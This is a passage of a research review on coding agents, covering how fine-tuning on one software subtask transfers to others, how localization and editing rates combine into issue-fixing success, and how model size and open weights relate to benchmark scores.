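| Both of these | 493 | 11.0% |
| All four kinds | 704 | 17.0% |

Adding 280 general trajectories to the issue-fixing ones made no difference. Adding 211 test-writing and library trajectories raised the score by 6 points, or 30 issues. The number of added examples is a weak explanation for this gain, because the 280 general ones had no effect. Practice at writing tests that reproduce a bug probably helps an agent fix bugs.

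Hybrid-Gym goes a step further and leaves out all the tasks on which it measures success. Xie and colleagues first had a model sort the actions in successful trajectories by purpose. These are the main shares for the three target tasks and the four training tasks that the team then designed:

| Task | Exploring the project | Writing the solution | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Target:* issue fixing | 49% | 13% | 28% |
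| *Target:* test writing | 40% | 16% | 26% |
| *Target:* library building | 27% | 54% | 11% |
| *Training:* function localization | 78% | 17% | 3% |
| *Training:* issue localization | 66% | 24% | 0.3% |
| *Training:* dependency search | 56% | 35% | 3% |
| *Training:* function generation | 45% | 45% | 9% |

The target tasks share a lot of exploration, and for issue fixing and test writing even the commands are similar. The text-search command `grep` makes up 35% of exploration in one and 37% in the other. Library building is less like the other two because more than half of its actions write code.

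In function localization, the agent gets a description of a function without its name and must find it in a project that has 2,925 functions on average. It answers by writing a short description at the right place in the code. Issue localization works the same way but starts from a bug report. In dependency search, the agent marks every function or class that a given function calls. In function generation, it rewrites a function whose body the team has deleted. The team kept 4,470 successful trajectories, mostly from Claude models and Qwen3-235B, and trained Qwen2.5-Coder on them.

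The next table compares the results for the 32B model with those for three public sets of issue-fixing trajectories, SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith:

| Training set | Kind of task | Trajectories | Issue fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | Test writing (SWT-Bench Verified) | Library building (Commit0 Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 8.3% |
| SWE-Gym | Issue fixing | 491 | 20.6% | 2.8% | 9.6% |
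| R2E-Gym | Issue fixing | 3,321 | 34.4% | 4.4% | 11.6% |
| SWE-smith | Issue fixing | 5,016 | 40.2% | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| SWE-Playground | Mixed, including all three targets | 704 | 31.2% | 16.2% | 14.0% |
| Hybrid-Gym | Localization, dependencies, functions | 4,470 | 32.4% | 16.9% | 13.5% |
| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Playground | Both of these | – | 33.6% | 21.0% | 15.5% |

Training on Hybrid-Gym, which contains no examples of issue fixing, test writing or library building, raised scores on them by 25.4, 7.9 and 5.1 points respectively. Two of the three issue-fixing training sets lowered test-writing scores, and SWE-Gym reduced the number of test-writing tasks solved from 39 to 12. These drops are the clearest evidence that training on one subtask can harm performance on another, because they show that the harm also occurs when a model works as an agent with tools, not only when it answers in a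 single reply.

Training on SWE-smith, the third issue-fixing set, did not cause the same harm. In a harness, the trained model became slightly better at writing tests and building libraries. It appears to be SWE-agent-LM-32B, the model that lost 7.2 points on repair in the Django experiments.

The library scores are the least reliable. On Commit0 Lite, the SWE-Playground paper reports 6.6% for the untrained 32B model and 10.4% for its own trained model, while the Hybrid-Gym paper reports 8.3% and 14.0% for the same two models. Because the two papers' scores for the same model differ by about 2 to 4 points, a 5-point gain is weaker evidence of improvement.

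### What makes a training task useful

From their analysis, Xie and colleagues derived four principles for designing training tasks. A task should end in the same kind of output as the target tasks, make the agent explore a project, require real decisions, and need little setup. The last principle is about cost, and the team met it by avoiding tasks that need a working installation of each project. They tested each of the other three with a training task that breaks it, measuring the effect on 50 of the easier SWE-bench issues:

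- **Output.** Agents did function localization as before but put their answer in a message instead of editing the code. Performance on issues collapsed, although the search was the same.
- **Exploration.** Agents solved LiveCodeBench problems inside a dummy project, with the usual tools. This helped less than writing descriptions for functions in real projects.
- **Decisions.** Agents renamed a function at a known place. This helped less than writing descriptions, which in turn helped less than function localization.

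These tests used only 50 issues and measured only issue fixing, so they can establish large effects, such as the collapse after removing the edits, but not the exact order of the tasks. The collapse resembles another unintended effect of format. Training on trajectories from the model o3-mini made the student worse because o3-mini tended to put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate turns. The student learned to write turns of pure reasoning and stopped calling tools. The same trajectories helped once the team joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed.

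Training a model only to search for code can substantially improve its ability to fix issues. Training the 7B model on 500 function-localization trajectories, which contain no fixes, raised its issue-fixing rate from 1.8% to 12.8%. Training it instead on SWE-Gym's 491 issue-fixing trajectories raised the rate to 10.6%. The difference between the two results is small enough to be chance.

Familiarity with the test projects doesn't explain the gains. With 500 trajectories, training on 500 different projects worked better than training on seven, and training on the 12 projects that SWE-bench uses didn't help any further.

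### Skill at the task and skill with the harness

Hybrid-Gym trained and tested its models in the same harness, OpenHands, so some of the gains may come from the models learning to use that harness. The 32B model got stuck repeating an action in 29% of its attempts at SWE-bench issues before training and in 2% afterwards. The share of patches in the right file rose from 46% to 75%. But the model also fixed roughly 43% of the issues for which it found the right file, up from 15%, so better searching doesn't explain all of the improvement.

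Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What vs. Learning How*, separated the two skills experimentally. They used a small model, Qwen3-4B, and mostly tasks outside software. In one benchmark, the model has to call a series of functions, and the team tested several formats for writing the calls. Fine-tuning on successful trajectories in one format raised the score in that format from 44.6% to 53.8% but lowered the score in another from 33.5% to 0.1%.

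The team then tried to recover a skill that had seemingly vanished. They wrote practice instructions that spell out every step of the solution, so that the model only has to carry them out in the required format. These are the scores in the first format:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6% |
| Real tasks, in other formats | 8.5% |
| Practice instructions, in this format | 32.5% |
| Both | 58.8% |

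The model's score fell sharply after training on real tasks in other formats. The model had still learned something useful about the tasks, because adding practice that contained almost no task knowledge raised its score well above where it started. A large drop after fine-tuning can therefore be mostly a loss of fluency with one interface, which fairly little extra training can repair. Some of the losses in the Django experiments may have the same cause, but nobody has tried adding similar practice there.

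Reinforcement learning did much less harm to performance outside the training setup. When Lee and colleagues used it to train the base model on a set of medical-record tasks in one harness, its score in that harness rose from 36% to 60%, and its scores in three other harnesses stayed level or rose. In the Django experiments, DeepSWE-Preview was the only model with more gains than losses, and its developers trained it with reinforcement learning alone. It also has a different base model, so that comparison is only suggestive.

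### Models trained on many tasks at once

The leading models train on far more kinds of task than any of these, but their developers have still run into the problem. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls it "capability imbalance" or the "see-saw" effect, where improving one skill makes others worse.

Several developers now train separate specialist models and then combine them into one. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes specialists in web development, user experience, single-turn problems and software engineering. Usually, a student model generates its own answers, and the specialist for each kind of task acts as a teacher, grading them token by token. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. *MOPD* (2026) reports that a student with 309 billion parameters matched or beat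 the relevant specialist on most benchmarks.

The method reduces the conflict between skills but doesn't make a model equally good at everything. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that combines five specialists and was trained in deliberately varied harnesses. Its developers rank it second to Claude Opus 4.8 on repository work but list terminal and scientific tasks as areas to improve.

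Closed models are uneven on the Django tasks too. Shibaev and colleagues scored Gemini 3 Pro at 86% on generation and 78% on completion, almost the same as GPT-5 (85% and 78%). But on repair, Gemini scored 61% and GPT-5 scored 80%. With 359 tasks, chance can't explain a gap that large. Differences in training might explain it, but outsiders can't check, and the models differ in many other ways.

Two experiments by Surge AI are more direct, because they compare a large model before and after training. In the first, Mehta and colleagues took Kimi K2.7 Code, which has about a trillion parameters, and applied reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks that Surge AI's experts had written. The reward was

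reward = share of the requested checks passed, or 0 if any existing test fails

A patch that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25, and one that passes all 12 but breaks something else earns nothing. The partial credit lets the model learn from tasks it can't yet finish. Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
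| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The model improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon while using an unfamiliar harness. Together, the gains are too large to be due to chance, although each score comes from a single run or a public leaderboard, and the SWE-Marathon gain is only four tasks.

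The team also read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model solved. In one, the base model built nearly all of a feature but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. The trained model put them where the task required. In other attempts, it tested more than the cases it had written code for and took care not to break existing behaviour, as the reward encouraged. These habits would help with many subtasks, but the team read only the trained model's successes, which give little evidence of how common the habits are.

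In the second experiment, the training included no software tasks. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks, such as reconciling spreadsheets and planning schedules, first with example trajectories and then with reinforcement learning. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model solved 77 issues that the base model had failed and, by implication, failed about 35 that the base model had solved, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

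After training, the model also ran a formal test in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%, and its patches added about a quarter as many lines. Ritchie and colleagues think long tasks of any kind teach a model to keep track of its goals and check its work, but they say greater persistence or better tool use could also explain part of the gain. They didn't train a second copy on an equal amount of software work for comparison.

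Both experiments suggest that narrow post-training needn't damage a large model's other skills, at least when it includes reinforcement learning on long tasks. The evidence comes from one company testing its own training data and covers mostly complete jobs. Neither team scored fault localization, test writing or code review separately, so performance on one of them could have declined unnoticed while the total scores rose.

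## How subtask abilities combine into end-to-end success

A gain in one subtask can hide a loss in another, because an end-to-end score reports only their combined effect. The simplest model of that effect treats a fix as two steps, finding the right place and then making the right change:

P(success) = P(locate) × P(edit correctly, given the right location)

### Two models with the same total

Suppose model A nearly always finds the right place but then gets only half of its edits right, while model B searches worse and edits better. In percent:

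| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right place | 95 | 60 |
| Edits correctly once there | 50 | 80 |
| **Resolves the issue** | **47.5** | **48** |
| Resolves with 5 more points at locating | 50 | 52 |
| Resolves with 5 more points at editing | 52.3 | 51 |
| Resolves with perfect locating | 50 | 80 |
| Resolves with perfect editing | 95 | 60 |

On a benchmark of 500 issues, the two models would finish two or three issues apart. But an extra point of editing skill is worth 0.95 points to A and only 0.60 to B, while an extra point of locating skill is worth 0.50 to A and 0.80 to B. Point for point, it always pays more to improve the weaker step. A system that used A to search and B to edit could resolve 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. (The same multiplication underlies the geometric mean, one way of combining task scores into a single number.)

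Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RPG*, found a real pair like this. They ran agents on 163 tasks from Python and Java projects and had GPT-5.6 Sol identify the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. One pair used the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in two harnesses. These are percentages of all runs:

| Harness | Resolved | Missed a requirement | Faulty code or checking | Planning and other |
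|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 40.5 | 26.4 | 23.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Code | 39.3 | 40.5 | 7.4 | 12.8 |

Many of the missed requirements are not written in the issue. In one task, a user complains that importing tab-separated files strips spaces, and the fix must not change how comma-separated files are imported.

The team picked this pair out of 18 combinations of model and harness, but the differences are still larger than chance would usually produce with 163 tasks. The judge's labels matched human labels in 46 of the 50 runs checked. Both rows use the same model, so the harness probably caused the difference in profile.

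### Success rates at each step

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, published enough numbers to fill in the formula for real models. They ran three sizes of Nemotron-3 on SWE-bench Verified, and a judge model labeled the earliest failed step in each unresolved run. Dividing the failures at a step by the number of runs that got that far gives the step's failure rate, and the rest is its success rate:

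| Model | Right file | Right lines | Correct patch | Verification | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 58% | 88% | 53% | 94% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 75% | 93% | 64% | 97% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 94% | 96% | 75% | 96% | 65.8% |

The four rates multiply to the last column by definition, so the table doesn't test the product rule. It does show where each model loses the most. If the 30B model matched the 550B model at finding files, and nothing else changed, it would resolve about 41% of issues. If it matched the larger model at writing patches instead, it would resolve about 36%. The 550B model, by contrast, would gain about 21 points from perfect patches and only about 4 from perfect file search.

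A model can fail at the "right file" step because it gave up early or because it searched badly, and the failure labels barely distinguish the two. The 30B model ended 28% of its runs without editing any source file. When Fan and colleagues removed the tool that kept a running plan, the model's median run shrank from 40 turns to 5, and file localization rose from 56% to 74% of its failures.

The tools a model has also affect its results. When Mistral Medium 3.5 had only a command line instead of the full set of tools, the share of runs in which it reached the right file fell from about 95% to about 77%, and its pass rate fell from 68.6% to 45.4%.

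### Where the product rule fails

Benchmarks that score subtasks separately usually test editing on every issue, including those where the model would not have found the code to change. Multiplying the localization and editing scores then gives the end-to-end success rate only if success at one step is independent of success at the other, but issues that are hard to localize also tend to be hard to fix.

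Imagine a benchmark in which half of the issues are easy. A model locates 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, and given the location it correctly edits 85% and 15%. Its average scores are 70% and 50%, which multiply to 35%. But it actually resolves 0.95 × 0.85 ≈ 81% of the easy issues and 0.45 × 0.15 ≈ 7% of the hard ones, or 44% overall. The general rule is

average success = average locating rate × average editing rate + covariance

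where the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together across issues. Here it is almost 9 points.

Retries also break the rule. If model B could always tell from a failed test that it was in the wrong place, and its second search had the same odds as its first, it would find the right place 84% of the time and resolve 67% of issues. A second search would raise A only from 47.5% to just under 50%. A second try at editing would favour A, raising it to 71% and B to 58%. Two models that tie with one try can therefore resolve very different shares of issues in an agent that allows retries. The result depends partly on how well they write and read tests, which the search and editing scores don't measure.

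Agents that go back to revise their work can also destroy a good fix. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 agent runs, comparing what each agent opened, read and edited with the reference patch. In five failed runs, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and later overwrote it. All five discarded patches passed the benchmark's tests. By a looser measure, based on shared words in the code, agents wrote something close to the fix and then damaged it in 97 of the 914 failures the team classified in detail.

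The rule also assumes that a fix has one right location. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that successful patches change the same file as the reference more than 90% of the time, but the same function in only about a third of cases on one benchmark. Kim and colleagues found much closer agreement. On 350 issues that at least two models solved, the successful patches changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. Those issues are probably easier than average, and the two studies may match functions differently. For now, file-level scores are safer to use in the formula.

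### Which step fails most often

In 2024, localization still looked like a major obstacle. *Lingma SWE-GPT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compared the locations of nine models' patches with those of the reference patches on SWE-bench Verified. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was 74.3% accurate for files, but only 58.1% for functions and 54.9% for smaller blocks of code.

Models that located faults better also tended to resolve more issues. The rank correlation between function accuracy and issues resolved is 0.80 across the nine models. That doesn't prove that better searching caused the extra fixes, since a stronger model is likely to be better at both. One model is also badly out of line:

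| Model | Function accuracy | Issues resolved | Resolved ÷ located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.1% | 35.4% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 55.7% | 31.8% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.0% | 17.2% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45.7% | 25.4% | 56% |

Llama 3.1 70B located functions better than Qwen2.5 72B but fixed far fewer issues. The last column is a rough estimate of the editing rate, and it is too high wherever a fix in a different function also worked.

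*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using mini-SWE-agent. Each model attempted each task three times, and 657 of the 900 attempts resolved the issue. Three of the researchers then read the logs and patches of the 243 failures and gave each failure one label, for its earliest decisive mistake.

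| Stage | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | 71 | 29% | Removed the body of a web response but left a header that no longer applied |
| Localization | 17 | 7% | Changed the main database classes but missed a related one in the PostgreSQL folder |
| Strategy and logic | 90 | 37% | Changed how a table is written to a file but not how it is read back |
| Implementation | 4 | 2% | Ran a text-replacement command that changed nothing and reported no error |
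| Validation and test constraints | 61 | 25% | Stored a length as text where the test wanted an integer |

Localization failures were rare here, and in most of them the model found the main location but missed another. In 40 of the 61 validation failures, the researchers judged the patch to be a reasonable fix that the tests rejected for a detail the issue didn't mention. Those 40 failures are weak evidence about the model's ability at any step.

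The counts are less precise than they look. Gemini's 82 failures come from only 31 tasks, because it usually failed the same task all three times, so replacing a few tasks could have noticeably changed the share of failures in each category. The choice of category is also debatable. The patch in the table-writing example lacks a method for reading the table back, which could count as a missed location instead of faulty logic. A single label also can't describe a patch with several faults, and *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) reports that such patches are possible on the complex tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

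Kim and colleagues used an automatic method and got a similar result on SWE-bench Verified. With the harness SWE-Agent, the five stronger models had edited the right functions in 65% to 69% of their failures. But on PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in four programming languages, GPT-5's share fell from 68% to 31%. In most of its failures there, it had missed relevant files or functions or edited the wrong ones.

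Whether strong models have mostly solved localization seems to depend on the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of well-known Python projects, where models may remember where the relevant code is. In *LoLBench* (2026), which uses large software systems, localization was the largest source of failure for 19 of 28 agents, and editing was the largest for the other nine. In nearly all of the localization failures, the patch reached some of the necessary files but missed others. *RepoLaunch* (2026) also lists localization as a major cause of failure on multi-language and Windows tasks. *SWE-Next* (2026), however, attributes 75.7% of failures to the quality of the patch, which was usually in the correct part of the project.

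Failure labels show where a run went wrong, but not how much fixing that step would help. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents one piece of correct information at a time. Of the five kinds of hint, a test that reproduces the bug helped most on every benchmark. The location of the edit ranked second on SWE-bench Verified but fourth on two newer benchmarks, where information about how the code runs and which functions to call also helped more.

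The comparison somewhat favours tests, because Li and colleagues supplied the benchmark's own test, which revealed part of the grading criteria. They got the same order when a stronger model produced the hints, though, so the leak probably doesn't explain all of the tests' advantage.

Kim and colleagues tried a smaller hint. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the reference patch changes, they told it that the file was relevant. The pass rate rose 4.6 points, from 66.0% to 70.6%. The agent had already opened the file when it got the hint, so the gain came from knowing that the file was relevant. A localization score based on which files an agent opens would not measure whether the agent knows this.

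### Explaining, coding and testing the same problem

Understanding a problem, writing the code and writing the tests can also come apart when there is nothing to search. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, studied this with 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and models that included DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B. They scored three skills for each model:

| Skill | What the model writes | Score |
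|---|---|---|
| Explaining | An analysis of the problem, without code | Another model's grade, based on the official analysis |
| Coding | A program | Share of problems on which it passes every official test |
| Test writing | Inputs for tests | Share of problems on which the tests catch every wrong human program that the official tests catch |

The explanations usually scored up to 20 points higher than the code, with the largest gap on medium-difficulty problems. Both scores fell as the problems got harder, but test-writing scores dipped on the medium problems and recovered on the hardest ones.

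These curves alone are weak evidence of separate skills, because a grade for an explanation and a pass-or-fail test of a program aren't on the same scale. Zhang and colleagues think medium problems have the most unusual cases to cover, so the dip in test-writing scores may also reflect the problems more than the models.

The experiments with added information are more convincing. The official explanation greatly improved the models' code on harder problems, while a model's own explanation made little difference. The official explanation didn't noticeably improve test writing, but a correct program did. Knowing how to solve a problem is therefore not enough to write good tests for it.

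One model's strength could also make up for another's weakness, as when A and B are paired. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is good at implementation, did about as well with explanations from stronger reasoning models as with the official explanations.

The study also suggests a limit on how much retries can help. Models' programs passed the models' own tests up to 40 percentage points more often than they passed the official ones. When the expected outputs came from the official solution instead, the gap was at most 5 points. A model that misunderstands a problem can write the same mistake into both the program and the test, so the test passes and doesn't trigger a retry.

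### What a subtask score can predict

A subtask score can set limits on the end-to-end result without any assumption about which issues are hard. Suppose a benchmark measures locating on every issue, and editing on every issue with the location supplied. If a fix needs both and the model gets one try, then

locating + editing − 1 ≤ success ≤ the lower of the two scores

If an agent scores 95% on one step and 50% on the other, its end-to-end success rate must be between 45% and 50%. If it scores 60% and 80%, the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A very low score on a necessary step is therefore informative by itself, because skill at the other step can't make up for it. A high score rules out much less, as the Llama 3.1 70B example showed. Success can exceed the upper limit if the agent is allowed retries, and can fall below the lower limit if the harness cuts runs short.

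Predicting how much an improvement in one subtask will raise end-to-end success requires knowing the model's abilities on the other subtasks. In the Hybrid-Gym experiments, a small model fixed far more issues after training only to find functions, which makes sense if poor searching was holding it back. The 550B Nemotron model would gain about 4 points on SWE-bench Verified from perfect file search, and probably less, because issues whose files are hard to find are likely to be harder to fix too. On a large system where one fix spans several modules, the same training might help a strong model much more.

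## Whether size or open weights predict performance

It is easier to look up whether a model's weights are open and, if so, how many parameters it has than to score the model on every subtask. Either fact might correlate with performance across many models, and might also help someone choose the better of two models for a subtask such as writing tests. The second use requires a much stronger correlation, because a trend across many models can be real and still not help predict which of two models is better.

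### What "size" means

A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing layer picks a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, and the number of parameters active for each token determines how much computation it does, at roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter.

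DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Qwen2.5-72B is dense, so it uses all 72 billion. DeepSeek-V3 is therefore about nine times as large as the Qwen model by total parameters, but about half as large by parameters used per token. The size of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which was tested in FAUN-Eval, is ambiguous in the same way.

Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models. Names such as "mini" and "Flash" only indicate a model's place in one company's range, which doesn't always predict performance. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, beat Gemini 3 Pro on average in the OpenHands Index. The usable evidence on size therefore comes from open-weight models. Some of these are large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

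The clearest test of whether size predicts performance compares models of different sizes within one family, which a single developer built at about the same time, with the same design and mostly the same data. When two models come from different families, a difference in developer, design, age or data could also explain why one does better.

### Twenty-two tasks about text

In *SELU*, Peña and Herbold (2025) tested how well models understand the text that surrounds code. Their 22 tasks, none of which involves writing code, include deciding whether an issue reports a bug, estimating the effort a job will take and working out why moderators closed a question.

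They fine-tuned 22 open-weight models, from 60 million to 7 billion parameters, on each task that the model's design allowed. All the models got the same training data and nearly the same settings. These are average scores over 20 of the tasks, where 1 is perfect:

| Family | Sizes | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M, 345M, 774M, 1.5B | 0.734, 0.740, 0.746, 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.739, 0.747 |
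| ModernBERT | 150M, 396M | 0.709, 0.724 |
| CodeT5+ | 220M, 770M | 0.714, 0.731 |
| T5 | 60M, 223M, 738M, 3B | 0.625, 0.716, 0.733, 0.715 |
| StarCoder2 | 3B, 7B | 0.734, 0.679 |
| BERT | 110M, 340M | 0.716, 0.626 |
| RoBERTa | 125M, 355M | 0.711, 0.574 |

The table has twelve steps from one model size to the next, and the score rises in eight. Most of the gains are tiny. The largest GPT-2 has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but scores only 0.021 higher, while a typical model's score varies by more than 0.1 from task to task. Across all 22 models, the rank correlation between size and score is about 0.34, below the roughly 0.42 needed for statistical significance.

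Two of the drops, for BERT large and RoBERTa large, are probably artefacts of the training settings. Peña and Herbold suspect that these models needed more carefully chosen settings than the shared ones. Training every model with the same settings removes differences in training effort, but settings that suit a small model may not suit a larger version of it. The study also tests no model above 7 billion parameters, so it can't show what happens at the sizes developers now use for coding agents.

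### Size and work across several files

Size matters more in *DependEval* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models understand how the files in a project depend on one another. It has three tasks in eight programming languages:

- **Dependency recognition.** The model gets several files and has to list them so that each comes after the files it calls. Only an exactly correct order counts.
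- **Repository construction.** The model gets a description of a project and of each file, and has to work out which files should call which. The score measures the overlap with the real structure.
- **Multi-file editing.** The model adds a feature across two to four linked files, and a judge model grades the result against a reference that GPT-4o drafted and people corrected.

Averaging over the eight languages gives these scores for the four families with usable results at more than one size:

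| Family | Sizes | Recognition | Construction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3B, 7B, 32B | 7.6, 23.5, 55.1 | 6.9, 18.0, 40.8 | 6.3, 16.6, 35.1 |
| Yi-Coder | 1.5B, 9B | 5.7, 13.8 | 8.5, 32.2 | 1.1, 10.5 |
| CodeLlama | 7B, 13B, 34B | 7.5, 8.3, 4.8 | 20.4, 22.1, 24.1 | 12.9, 15.8, 24.6 |
| Granite Code | 3B, 8B | 9.1, 6.2 | 19.7, 15.1 | 6.0, 14.5 |

(All are the versions trained to follow instructions. The table leaves out the 14B Qwen model because the paper prints identical task scores for its two versions but different averages.)

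Editing scores improve at all six steps up in model size, construction scores at five and recognition scores at four. So within these families, size predicts editing performance more reliably than recognition performance. The two drops in recognition are weak evidence against size, however, because all the scores involved are below 10%, which leaves little room for a real decline. Many of the recognition scores also don't correspond to a whole number of the 180 tasks in each language. That suggests the team left out replies it couldn't read, so different models may have been scored on different tasks.

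Parameter count predicts performance much less reliably across model families. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averages 43.7 over the three tasks, against 35.6 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B, a model more than twice its size. Du and colleagues attribute the smaller model's lead to its specialised training. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scores 45.7 on recognition, against 4.8 for the 34B CodeLlama, but CodeLlama leads on editing by 24.6 to 19.6.

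Within the same model family, size can also help with one subtask and do nothing for another. *BINMETRIC* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve older models on binary analysis, which means understanding a compiled program without its source code. In one task, the model names the kind of algorithm a function implements. In another, it writes a short program in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's instructions.

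Between the 7B and 34B versions of CodeLlama, accuracy at naming the algorithm rose from 36% to 65%, while the share of assembly programs that compiled fell from 68% to 63%. Between the 7B and 33B versions of DeepSeek-Coder, naming accuracy rose from 48% to 71%, while the share that compiled fell from 41% to 16%. The larger models were therefore somewhat worse at assembly syntax, but no model could really do the task, since fewer than 1% of all the assembly programs met its requirements.

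For whole jobs the trend is clearer. Each larger Nemotron-3 model resolved far more issues than the next size down.

### Different results at the same size

Another way to judge how much size matters is to compare models of the same size. On HEPToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, two 14-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 and 0.336. Size cannot explain the gap, but the comparison does not show what does, because models from different developers differ in nearly everything else.

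In *DependEval*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B averages 20.9 before post-training and 43.7 after it, with the same number of parameters. That 23-point gain is almost as large as the 24-point gap between the instruction-tuned 7B and 32B versions.

The harness can matter about as much. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, collected published results on SWE-bench Verified, including four for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

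| Harness | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Moatless Tools | 39.0% |
| AutoCodeRover | 46.2% |
| Agentless | 50.8% |
| OpenHands | 53.0% |

Every row uses the same model, so size cannot explain the 14-point spread in the results. Different teams produced them, so spending limits and other settings may have contributed. The 32B model that Zeng and colleagues trained improved from 38.0% to 47.0% when it made eight attempts at each issue and a second model chose among them.

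The Django experiments included two pairs of models trained for issue fixing, each with a 7B and a 32B version from the same team. The 32B version's resolution rate was about 15 points higher in one pair and 25 points higher in the other. The harness effect is at the lower end of that range, so these results don't show that the harness matters more than a fourfold difference in size. But it is large enough that a 10-point lead can't be credited to size if the two models ran in different harnesses.

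### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model he calculated

lag at release = date the weights became public − date a public closed model first reached the same score

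Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, scores 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The best closed model on that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

These figures compare only the best open-weight model with the leading closed models. The typical open-weight model is further behind. The figures also exclude models that companies have built but not released.

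The research group Epoch AI has made similar estimates for several fields, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects. Set beside Raschka's figure, they show that the lag depends on the kind of work:

| What the measure covers | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch's index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
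| Cybersecurity, Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |

On Epoch's general index, the four months correspond to 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in that field at the time. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put GLM-5.3 at 160 points, compared with 171 for the two leading closed models, and warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after all three of Epoch's estimates, so the lags in the last three rows may have changed.

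The gap also seems to depend on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private tasks. Leaked answers or training aimed at well-known tests may raise open-weight models' public scores more than closed models' scores, or the public and private benchmarks may measure different abilities. In either case, the larger lag is the better estimate for someone with private code.

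None of these estimates is for fault localization, test writing or review. The closest evidence on separate subtasks is older and compares particular models.

### Leads that change with the task

In *DependEval*, the best open-weight model has the highest overall average, but not the highest score on every task:

| Model | Access | Recognition | Construction | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 69.7 | 51.8 | 41.5 |
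| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Open | 55.1 | 40.8 | 35.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 42.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Closed | 49.5 | 35.1 | 42.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 48.6 | 32.3 | 39.7 |

In all eight languages, DeepSeek-V3 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet on recognition but trails it on editing. Such a consistent split would almost never arise by chance. Du and colleagues suggest that closed models reason and generalise better on the harder tasks.

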